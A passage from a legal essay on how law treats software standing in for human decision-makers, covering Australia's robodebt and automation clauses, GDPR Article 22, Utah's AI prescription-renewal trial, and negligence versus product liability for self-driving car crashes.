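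The guidance urges caution about letting computers exercise discretion but doesn't ban it. Its examples of judgement include granting a licence and deciding whether someone is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable efforts. A department should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating such decisions. Senate committees will also check whether a program might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration.

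The previous version, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), suggested that the agency could automate some judgements by setting out in advance when its usual decision-maker would always, or never, be satisfied. For instance, it might decide that a week in hospital always counts as special circumstances. A human has then made the judgement for a whole class of cases, much as the programmer in *Quoine* set a price before anyone traded at it. This is probably the most honest source of judgement for a rules-based program, but it works only for cases that someone foresaw, so an official would still have to decide the case of the cleaner whose reason fits none of the listed circumstances.

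### "Reasonable steps" as a standard of care

The November 2025 guidance also said that legislation would usually require whoever arranges for the system to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that its decisions "could validly be made by a natural person under the legislation". This test comes close to a standard of care for official software. The March 2026 version drops it and refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for the current safeguards.

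As in negligence, the duty is to take care, so a bad result doesn't prove a breach. A Secretary who had lawyers check the program's rules, tested it on old cases and reviewed a sample of new ones might comply even if some decisions were invalid. The people affected could still challenge those decisions. But the guidance doesn't cover what happens if the Secretary takes no steps, and a claimant who received a valid decision might have no way to complain about that failure.

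The benchmark is lower than the one in negligence, because the natural person in this test only has to act lawfully, not with reasonable care. Officials can validly make poor decisions. One might waive hardly any debts and another most of them, and a court that reviews only legality might let both sets of decisions stand. A program that is always as strict as the strictest lawful official would pass the test, even though it would apply that strictness to every claimant in the country. The same guidance used a higher benchmark for correcting mistakes, under which someone should have the power to replace a computer's decision that was not "the correct or preferable one".

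The word "could" is also ambiguous. If a program refused waivers at random, a human official could validly have refused many of the same people, so on a narrow reading those refusals would pass. The better reading also considers how the program reached its answer, because validity in administrative law depends heavily on what the decision-maker considered. An official who decided by tossing a coin would be acting unlawfully even if the result was sensible. On this reading, "reasonable steps" must include finding out which facts the program uses and which it ignores. This is easy to check in a payment formula but much harder in a system that has learned from thousands of past decisions.

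### Robodebt

Section 6A had been in force for 14 years when the Australian government began the debt-recovery scheme known as robodebt in 2015. The scheme compared tax office records of people's annual income with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If someone didn't explain a difference, the system could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

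A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, lose her job, and claim benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Based on that average, she seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so the system claims money back. But her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so she owes nothing.

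In 2017 a Senate committee found a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage of the scheme, as Huggins notes. In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that income averaging had not been enough to establish her debt. In July 2023, after the government had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, a Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful.

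Section 6A could not make the scheme lawful. It treats a computer's decision as the Secretary's, so a program can use only the powers the Secretary already has, and the Secretary had no power to raise a debt based on an average alone. An official who did the same calculation by hand would also have acted unlawfully.

Naming a responsible human wouldn't have stopped robodebt either, since section 6A already named the Secretary. The "reasonable steps" test might have, because a lawyer could have said whether a natural person was allowed to raise debts this way. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation. A duty to take reasonable steps would have made that warning harder to ignore, but only if someone could enforce the duty.

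### Newer clauses and the missing framework

Parliament went further than section 6A in 2026, when it amended the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum said these include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. This responds directly to *Pintarich*, because if a computer can form a state of mind for legal purposes, a court no longer has to look for a human one.

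The government described the change more modestly, referring to "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments" in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The document also sets out an amendment requiring the scheme's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, thought the safeguards were too weak and that automated decisions would be harder to review. The bill became law on 20 August 2026.

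Since November 2025, human assessors in aged care have collected information about older people, and a compulsory tool has used it to classify how much funding each person can get. iTnews reports that assessors who disagreed with the tool couldn't override it. This is the reverse of the problem in *Pintarich*, where a computer-generated letter did not count as a decision because no human had reached the conclusion in it. By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. A later fix lets humans intervene only when a result is "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

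The Royal Commission recommended one consistent legal framework for automation across government, and said the government should consider a body to audit automated systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In November 2025 the drafting guidance said the department was developing legislation with standard provisions that individual statutes could apply. The March 2026 guidance no longer mentions this. In July 2026 the government again asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, and in September her spokesperson said consultations were continuing.

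Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let humans override high-risk decisions, and give people a right to quick review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. For now, many people can't tell whether a clause like section 6A has been used on them. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

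## Duties that only a human may perform

If a computer rejects an Australian's benefit claim, the claimant can argue that the program ignored something relevant, but section 6A prevents them from objecting that no human made the decision. In the European Union, that objection can succeed even if the computer's decision was correct.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article has no exception for accuracy. If a bank's software refuses a plumber a loan, the bank can break the rule even if the software rejects exactly the applicants its best loan officer would have rejected.

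Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by software, has three exceptions. A bank may leave a decision about a customer to software if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the customer's interests. A bank that relies on contract or consent must let the customer ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Functional equivalence clauses could fall under the third exception, but some countries limit them. Germany, for example, bars computers from exercising discretion.

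An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the decision in two. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided whom to lend to. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2023, holding that creating the score was itself an automated decision, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The ruling applies where the lender draws strongly on the score, so it might not apply if a loan officer also weighed other evidence about the applicant.

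### "Meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it with rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using software to assess someone's characteristics or behaviour). LOTI's guidance, *Humans in the lead* (2026), adds that human review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

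The Act also makes most solely automated decisions lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Britain has therefore largely replaced a duty to have a human decide with a duty to provide human intervention on request. Organisations don't owe people these safeguards if a human is meaningfully involved from the start, so they have a reason to look for the cheapest human involvement that qualifies.

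Ministers may make regulations under which there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement in particular cases. This is a deeming provision about a human instead of a machine. A minister could use it to provide that a clerk who approves 300 files an hour is, or is not, meaningfully involved, though Parliament would have to approve the regulations. The Act sets an easier test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not entirely automated if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if no one uses it.

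### Denying medical treatment in California

California has a stricter rule for health insurers, which often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Under an older state rule, "no individual" except a competent clinician could refuse a request on that ground, but this wording did not cover software. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and the statute has no exception for patients who consent.

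Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to pay for a child's powered wheelchair. The software can presumably approve the request in seconds, although SB 1120 also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, which, read literally, includes approvals. Treating refusals differently makes sense because a family that gets the wheelchair has nothing to contest. SB 1120 is also more specific than the British Act about what the human must do, requiring the clinician to consider the doctor's recommendation and the child's medical history and individual circumstances.

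### A bill to let AI prescribe

Other American lawmakers want to let software prescribe drugs. Federal law generally requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), introduced in January 2025, would extend that phrase to AI if a state statute authorised the technology to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

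H.R. 238 is a functional equivalence clause with two conditions. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose their licence, but the bill doesn't name anyone who would face a similar penalty for the software's mistakes. Its FDA condition would also have excluded chatbots, at least until recently, because the agency had not authorised any by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI directly, while some states have passed laws to reserve licences for humans, as the law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

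### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in practice toward letting software prescribe, without changing its statutes on who may do so. Since 2024 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the state launched a trial with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions.

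A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. The software covers about 190 drugs, and can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

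The legal terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. In most of the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. The agreement also has some small provisions that treat the software as meeting legal duties. For example, if the software follows the agreed procedures, it "shall be considered in compliance" with certain duties of telehealth providers, including documenting a patient's history and symptoms.

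The agreement also allows a human doctor to be the "named prescriber" on a renewal. The division promises not to discipline doctors merely for being named, provided they don't deal with the patient directly. The renewal keeps the form of a human prescription, but the named doctor doesn't have to exercise any judgement. Injured patients keep whatever legal remedies they had. However, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't yet settled whether the company would be as responsible as a doctor who signs a prescription.

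Human review is supposed to shrink in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has been sent. They then sample 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

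In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, such as laboratory results. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. They disagreed with the software in about 15 of every 100 cases overall, more often over a referral than over a renewal.

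The state also reported that at least one of two doctors approved 97% of recommended renewals, a figure the economics blog Marginal Revolution cited in calling the results "very reasonable". But the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also worked from information the software had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. The state has started an independent review.

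In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review made the trial safer, but it also means the early results can't show how safe the software would be on its own. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. At seven months, the trial was still in its first phase.

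The state nonetheless expanded the programme in October 2026, approving software from another company, Nolla Health, to write initial prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

### The argument for human-only duties

When the trial began, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. Applied to duties in general, this thought becomes an argument:

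1. Some duties exist partly to secure accountability, mercy or a hearing by another person.
2. Software can't provide these things.
3. So software that is as accurate as a human is not equivalent to one.

A cleaner wanted the Australian government to waive her A$900 debt. The "special circumstances" ground lets an official be merciful for reasons nobody wrote down. She may care about explaining herself to that official as well as about the money.

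The best argument against requiring a human however accurate software becomes is that many such requirements are accidental. Legislators wrote "physician" because nothing else could do a physician's work, and people found deeper reasons once software threatened to replace physicians. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears, though such fears wouldn't prove the doctors wrong. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah board, points out that patients' health often changes between renewals, and that blood thinners are dangerous for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer. His objection is about accuracy, and it would no longer apply if the software reliably found the ulcers. It is hard to deny that criminal sentences and pardons require a human regardless of accuracy, but that may be true of few prescription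 renewals.

The second premise is weakest on accountability. A legislature can make a company pay for its software's mistakes or take away its permit, and it can keep a human responsible while software does the work, as aviation does with the pilot. Software might even be able to make merciful exceptions, since a program trained on thousands of past waivers could recognise hardships that no rule mentions. It might also treat people more evenly than officials do, and it could give them more time to explain their circumstances. Utah's office has heard anecdotally that the chatbot is available at all hours, works in several languages and sometimes takes a more thorough medical history.

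This reply is less convincing for hearings. Someone who asks for mercy often wants to face a person who could be moved by the story and would have to live with refusing. A patient chatbot may produce a better record of what the cleaner said, but that may not substitute for being heard by a person. However, some people would much rather tell a machine about their debts.

Even if both premises are true, a law that requires a human to perform a duty may not secure what humans can provide. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. The reasons included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported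 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a way to pay routine claims faster.

A low rate of changes doesn't prove that the reviewers are useless, because the software may usually be right. Doctronic's reviewers disagreed with the software far more often than the Polish clerks did, but assessing it was their main purpose, and they may become less attentive as the work becomes routine. A better check would be to add known errors to the files and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, the legal requirement for human review isn't securing human judgement.

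Waiting for a human can also harm patients. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic said that all but five of the state's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment has received neither an accurate decision nor a hearing. So even if the argument shows that accurate software isn't equivalent to a human, it doesn't follow that the law should require a human.

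### A test for legislators

A legislator who has to decide whether software may perform a duty could ask these questions in order:

1. If the software always gave the right answer, would the people affected still lose something the duty was meant to give them? If not, a functional equivalence clause is suitable, and the legislator can concentrate on how well the software must perform.
2. Could the law provide what is missing in another way, for example by naming a company that must pay for mistakes? If so, the clause should include that.
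3. If it couldn't, does the loss arise only when the answer is unfavourable? If so, software can grant requests and only a human should refuse them.
4. Will the human have the time, information and authority to change the result, and will anyone check? If not, reserving the duty to humans will mostly produce signatures.

This test would probably let software handle routine prescription renewals once it can reliably detect changes in a patient's health and somebody is clearly liable for its mistakes. A judge would still have to impose criminal sentences, because even a defendant who receives the right sentence should be able to address the person who imposes it. For the child's wheelchair, the test leads to a rule like California's, provided that the clinician spends enough time on the file to review it.

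The cleaner's waiver is harder to classify. A program could safely grant the clear cases and leave any refusals to an official, but an official who sees only the cases the program didn't grant may start to assume they are all weak. The legislature could have the program also send the official some of the strong cases, unmarked, but the program would then save less time.

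## Negligence or product liability when software stands in for a person

Suppose a warehouse's alarm software does nothing during an hour of smouldering, and the fire burns down the house next door. Who pays for the house depends on whether the court judges the alarm as it would judge a watchman or as a product. Under negligence, the court examines conduct, and failing to respond to an hour of smouldering looks careless. If the court applies product liability instead, it examines the design and asks whether the maker could have added a sensor for the smell of smouldering at a price warehouses would pay. If not, the alarm probably had no defect.

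Most functional equivalence clauses don't choose between negligence and product liability. Michigan's general clause makes the software the driver only for traffic law, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves patients' existing remedies unchanged. Injured people and their lawyers therefore have to choose. In early 2018, a motorcyclist in San Francisco made an unexpected choice.

### Nilsson v General Motors

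On 7 December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt owned by Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was driving itself in the middle of three one-way lanes on Oak Street, with a safety driver at the wheel. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) reconstructs the crash from Cruise's report. At 12 miles an hour in heavy traffic, the Bolt began to move left into a gap between two vehicles. A minivan ahead slowed down, the gap started to close, and the Bolt returned to the middle lane. Oscar Nilsson had been riding his motorcycle between the middle and right lanes, a common practice in California, at about 17 miles an hour. He had moved into the space the Bolt was leaving, and the Bolt hit him. He fell and injured his neck and shoulder.

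Police blamed Nilsson in their report for passing on the right when it wasn't safe, as a GM spokesperson pointed out to Inverse. But Nilsson alleged in his complaint, which his lawyers at Lemberg Law quote, that he was riding behind the Bolt and continued straight after it had left the lane.

Nilsson alleged that the car itself drove "in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane", although most legal scholars had assumed that people hurt by automated cars would bring product liability claims. Casey thinks this was probably the first American court filing to accuse a robot of negligent driving. The defendant was still GM, because a Bolt cannot pay damages, and the complaint also alleged that GM itself owed Nilsson a duty of care.

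GM denied that it was to blame, but in its answer to the complaint it reportedly admitted that the Bolt had to use reasonable care in driving. The admission is surprising from a manufacturer because it gives a court reason to judge the car's behaviour as it would a driver's. No court did so, as GM had agreed to settle by early June 2018, according to The Star's *GM settles lawsuit with motorcyclist hit by self-driving car* (2018). An admission in one lawsuit also doesn't bind other manufacturers in later ones.

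### What Nilsson would have had to prove

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. If the court had judged the Bolt as a driver, the dispute about breach would have been fairly simple. A driver who has half left a lane should check that it is still empty before going back. Nilsson would have needed to show only that the software went back when a careful driver would not have, not why it did. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so his own riding would also have counted. If a jury had put his loss at $100,000 and his share at 40%, he would have received $60,000.

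Without GM's admission, a court might have held that only people and companies can be negligent. Nilsson would then have had to show that GM or Cruise had been careless, for instance in testing the car in traffic when its engineers knew it handled abandoned lane changes badly. He would have needed test records and internal emails to prove this, and he could still have lost, because a car can drive badly even if its engineers were careful.

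A design-defect claim starts from the product. In California, Nilsson could have argued that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or he could have shown that its design caused his injury, in which case GM would have had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In many other states, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Nilsson's experts might have proposed software that waits astride the lane marking until nobody is coming up from behind. GM's experts would presumably have replied that a car stopped across two lanes also causes crashes. The two sides would then be arguing about every lane change the software might abandon, and their experts may cost more than the damages for an injured shoulder.

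Nilsson might not have got that far, because product liability generally applies to products sold or otherwise supplied commercially, and Cruise was testing its own car. A robotaxi company that builds and runs its own fleet could try the same defence.

Under strict liability, Nilsson would have had to prove only that the Bolt injured him. American courts apply that rule to activities such as blasting, but not to ordinary driving. Product liability is strict only for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its maker's design, such as a Bolt with a miswired sensor. Software seldom has such defects, because every car gets the same copy. Even under a strict rule, GM would still have blamed Nilsson for part of the crash, because both vehicles moved into the same space on Oak Street.

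Casey thinks scholars exaggerate how hard it is to prove fault in software. Under the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer negligence from the accident itself, and automated cars record their accidents in great detail. When Joshua Brown died in a Tesla in 2016, a truck driver's account implied that Brown had been driving faster than 85 miles an hour, but the car's data put his speed at 74. Such records are most useful for judging conduct. They can show that a car moved into a lane occupied by a motorcycle, but they are less useful for showing that a different design would have done better across thousands of other journeys.

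### Abbott's "reasonable computer"

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, wants courts to judge some machines much as Nilsson's complaint did, in order to prevent accidents by encouraging businesses to use machines that are safer than people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law is stricter with machines than with people. Courts judge a person's accidents in negligence, but the same accidents caused by a computer fall under strict product liability.
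2. This discourages businesses from replacing people with machines.
3. Some machines are safer than the people they would replace, or soon will be.
4. So when a supplier proves that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine in negligence.

Abbott illustrates the first premise with three crane accidents. In the first, an operator mistakes the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passer-by, who must prove that the operator was careless. In the second, a crane tips over in normal use, and its maker is strictly liable. In the third, a crane run by a computer mistakes the drop-off point and drops its frame on someone. The law treats the third accident like the second, although it looks much more like the first.

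Abbott uses a hypothetical to show why more automation could be worth a weaker incentive to improve the machines. A person and a computer each drive 10 billion miles. The person causes one death every 100 million miles and the computer one every billion, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total only to 101, but replacing the person with a second copy of the original computer would reduce it to 20.

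The supplier would have to prove that its machine is safer on average. If Tesla predicted one death every 200 million miles and claimants showed that the real figure was one every 50 million, strict liability would apply again. The average would include everything the machine does, so a car that was unusually likely to hit white cars could still qualify if it crashed less often overall. The court would then examine what the computer did, and the supplier would pay if the computer had acted carelessly. This negligence test would cover only the part of the machine that does a person's job, such as a taxi's driving software but not its engine.

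### Is the law harder on machines?

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because "strict" product liability is often not very strict. In design-defect cases, courts usually weigh the cost of a safer design against the injuries it would prevent, much as they would in a negligence claim against the engineers. Casey argues that a design-defect claim requires fault just as negligence does, and calls the supposedly strict version a "zombie regime". The law firm Skadden similarly writes in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) that in many states, a manufacturer that took reasonable care and kept up with the state of the art generally isn't liable. Abbott concedes that the law is more complicated than a simple strict rule, but the argument depends on a large gap between strict liability and negligence.

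Judging the machine's act could be harsher on manufacturers than judging its design, so the reform that Abbott expects to lower their costs might raise them. A person who misses a red light is negligent even after 30 years of perfect driving. Suppose an automated car misses one red light in ten million. If its design is the best anyone could have built, a design claim fails. But if the car is judged as a driver, running the light is negligent, as it would be for a person.

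The second premise is doubtful if most crashes caused by people involve negligence. Suppose that over a certain distance people cause 100 crashes and are negligent in 90 of them, so they pay for 90. A company whose cars cause ten crashes over the same distance pays for at most ten, even under completely strict liability. If the crashes are equally serious, strict liability puts the company at a disadvantage only when its cars cause more than 90. Abbott cites a figure of 94% for crashes that involve human error. Not every error is negligent, but if the negligent share is anywhere near that high, strict liability disadvantages only machines that are barely safer than people, and there is little reason to speed up their adoption.

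The premise is partly right, however, because some crashes cost more than others. A claimant can rarely collect much more from an ordinary driver than the driver's insurance will pay, while a jury can order a carmaker to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. Product claims are also expensive to defend. But these are complaints about the size of awards and the cost of trials, and Abbott acknowledges that legislatures could limit awards directly by capping damages.

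### Who bears the loss when nobody was careless

Suppose a child runs out from between two parked vans and is hit by a driverless taxi, and even a careful human driver could not have stopped in time. Under negligence law, the taxi was not at fault, so her family bears the loss. Abbott replies that most consumers would rather avoid an injury than improve their odds of compensation for it. That is surely true, and it may be a good reason to want more automated taxis, but it is less comforting to this family, who didn't choose the taxi and get nothing from the company that profits from running it.

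A driverless fleet also makes these losses predictable. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that injured claimants will regularly lose because errors stop being the operator's fault and become "statistical certainties" within the technology. The paper mostly discusses people who rely on AI, such as doctors, but the same holds for driverless taxis. A company with enough cars can estimate how many people they will injure next year, though not which people, so the total is hard to call bad luck. The company can also buy insurance against those injuries more easily than any of the victims can.

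Another objection is that blame can't deter a machine. A driver who loses a lawsuit may drive more carefully afterwards, but the Bolt wouldn't have. Abbott accepts this, so he would have the supplier pay and then decide, for example, whether to spend another $10,000 per vehicle to cut the risk of accidents by 1%. A car can still be compared with a careful driver, because that comparison never depended on a guilty mind. Menlove lost even though he may have been doing his honest best with his haystack.

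When software replaces a person, a good liability rule has to influence how much the supplier spends on safety. If courts require only the care of a reasonable human, the supplier doesn't reduce the damages it owes by preventing crashes that no careful human could have avoided. Under strict liability, it saves money whenever preventing a crash costs less than paying for it. The difference matters little for a machine with human abilities, but if a car can detect a pedestrian in complete darkness, the human standard may leave its supplier with no financial reason to make many inexpensive safety improvements.

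### Judging people against computers

Abbott's answer to this is to raise the standard for everyone. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would judge human defendants against what a computer would have done. If a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 miles an hour, today the driver may not be liable for hitting the child if a reasonable person couldn't have stopped. Under Abbott's rule, a lawyer would show the jury that an automated version of the same car stops in about 100 feet, and the driver would have to pay. Courts would also compare computers with each other, so a self-driving Audi that hit the child might be judged against self-driving Volvos.

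The rule would apply only where the defendant could practicably have used a computer. Nobody would be liable under it for failing to buy a $1 million self-driving car, or for driving where regulations required a human driver.

A less radical version keeps the reasonable person standard and holds that a reasonable person would have let the computer drive. Abbott rejects it because of cases like black ice. If computers are safer in general but worse on ice, someone who drives on ice better than any computer would still be liable for choosing to drive. Comparing what the driver did with what the computer would have done avoids that result.

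Abbott presents the higher standard as an extension of *Vaughan v Menlove*, since clumsy people are already liable for failing to meet a standard that is beyond them. But most people can meet Menlove's standard most of the time, while eventually nobody could meet this one. Abbott admits that it would make human drivers "essentially strictly liable" for the harm they cause. They could keep driving if they were willing to pay for the accidents. That may be reasonable for someone who drives for pleasure, but it seems harsher for a plumber who could buy an automated van only by giving up most of a year's profit. The plumber's case would depend largely on how courts interpreted "practicable".

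The two steps are also hard to reconcile. Abbott defends the second by arguing that it would be unfair to deny compensation to people whose injuries a robot would have prevented. Yet under the first step, someone injured by a machine gets nothing if it drove as well as a reasonable person, even if a better machine would have avoided the injury. The steps make sense together as a plan for moving driving from people to computers, but not as an account of what victims are owed, at least until computers are measured against one another.

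### The reasonable algorithm

*The Reasonable Algorithm* (Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, 2018) proposes a reasonableness standard, like the one for professionals, for the decisions of programs that replace human judgement more generally. A patient can receive the same wrong diagnosis from a doctor or a program, and it is odd for a court to examine the doctor's decision in one case and the program's design in the other.

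It is hard to decide which programs should be judged under negligence. A thermostat makes decisions, in a sense, but it should not be held to a standard of reasonable care. Chagal-Feferkorn addressed this problem in a later article, *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), and Abbott would ask whether a person could reasonably have done the task. Functional equivalence clauses could help because a legislature that lets software satisfy a requirement for a driver or a physician has identified the human job, and a court can look up how carefully the law expects people to do it.

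### The computer driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose such a clause for lawsuits over automated cars. Legislatures would create a legal category called the "computer driver". If the software caused harm by driving in a way that would be negligent for a human, the victim could bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer. Unlike Michigan's general clause, this proposal has the stated purpose of compensating victims and specifies that the manufacturer would pay.

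The test resembles Abbott's, but its purpose is different. Abbott wants negligence to replace strict liability so that makers of safer machines pay less and the machines spread faster. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, recommends negligence so that people hurt in everyday crashes have a practical claim, and keeps product liability available for its usual role. They can't both be right about whether the test would make manufacturers pay more or less. For a case like Nilsson's, Koopman's view seems more plausible, because juries regularly decide whether someone changed lanes carelessly, and the lawyers don't need to hire software engineers.

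Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, the negligence test applies whether or not a manufacturer has proved that its cars are safer than human drivers, and a good average safety record is no defence. In another paper, on what counts as safe enough, they list avoiding negligent driving as a separate requirement, alongside posing less overall risk than human drivers and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The standard is that of a reasonable driver, which may be higher than that of an average driver.

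Treating the software as a driver has a further attraction in the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Software that drives is arguably both equipment and driver. Widen and Koopman worry that control over liability would shift from the states to the federal government if the law treated the software only as equipment.

Their scheme gets more complicated when a human and a computer share the driving. Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* divides operation into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets rules for when responsibility passes from one driver to the other. Koopman gave Congress a shorter version in 2023, according to AutoVision News, in which the computer has the duty of care while it is steering. In supervisory mode a human is meant to be watching, and Koopman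 wants to keep that person from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a machine they couldn't really control. The car would have to monitor the human's attention effectively, and the human would be required to intervene only when they could reasonably be expected to know they should.

### Benavides v Tesla

A Florida crash shows how much money can depend on that middle ground. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

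In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

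McGee was legally the driver, so the claimants had to argue that Tesla's product was defective rather than that it drove negligently. Casey's discussion of Joshua Brown's death suggests why Tesla might have expected to win. Brown held the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes in which he should have been holding it, despite seven warnings. Casey concluded that ignoring them ruled out a traditional failure-to-warn claim. But Benavides and Angulo weren't using Autopilot and had no warnings to ignore.

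Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups filed a brief in July 2026 asking the court to throw out the verdict, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that it opposes any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to order judgment for Tesla or a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the two sums above, the punitive award would then be about $128 million.

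The business groups are right that judging designs is a problem, because a jury that has heard about one dreadful crash can end up deciding what every car should contain. A conduct test would avoid this, since any driver who goes through an intersection at 62 miles an hour and hits a parked SUV is obviously careless. But the jury would first have to decide who was driving, and Tesla would say McGee was. A conduct test also wouldn't settle the $200 million in punitive damages. Those punish a company for its own behaviour, so a court has to examine what Tesla did, regardless of how the car drove.

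### The case for strict liability

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) considered crashes that investigators can't trace to a defect in design, manufacturing or programming, and suggested that the companies behind the machine might have to share liability as a common enterprise. Casey thinks data logs will make such unexplained crashes rare.

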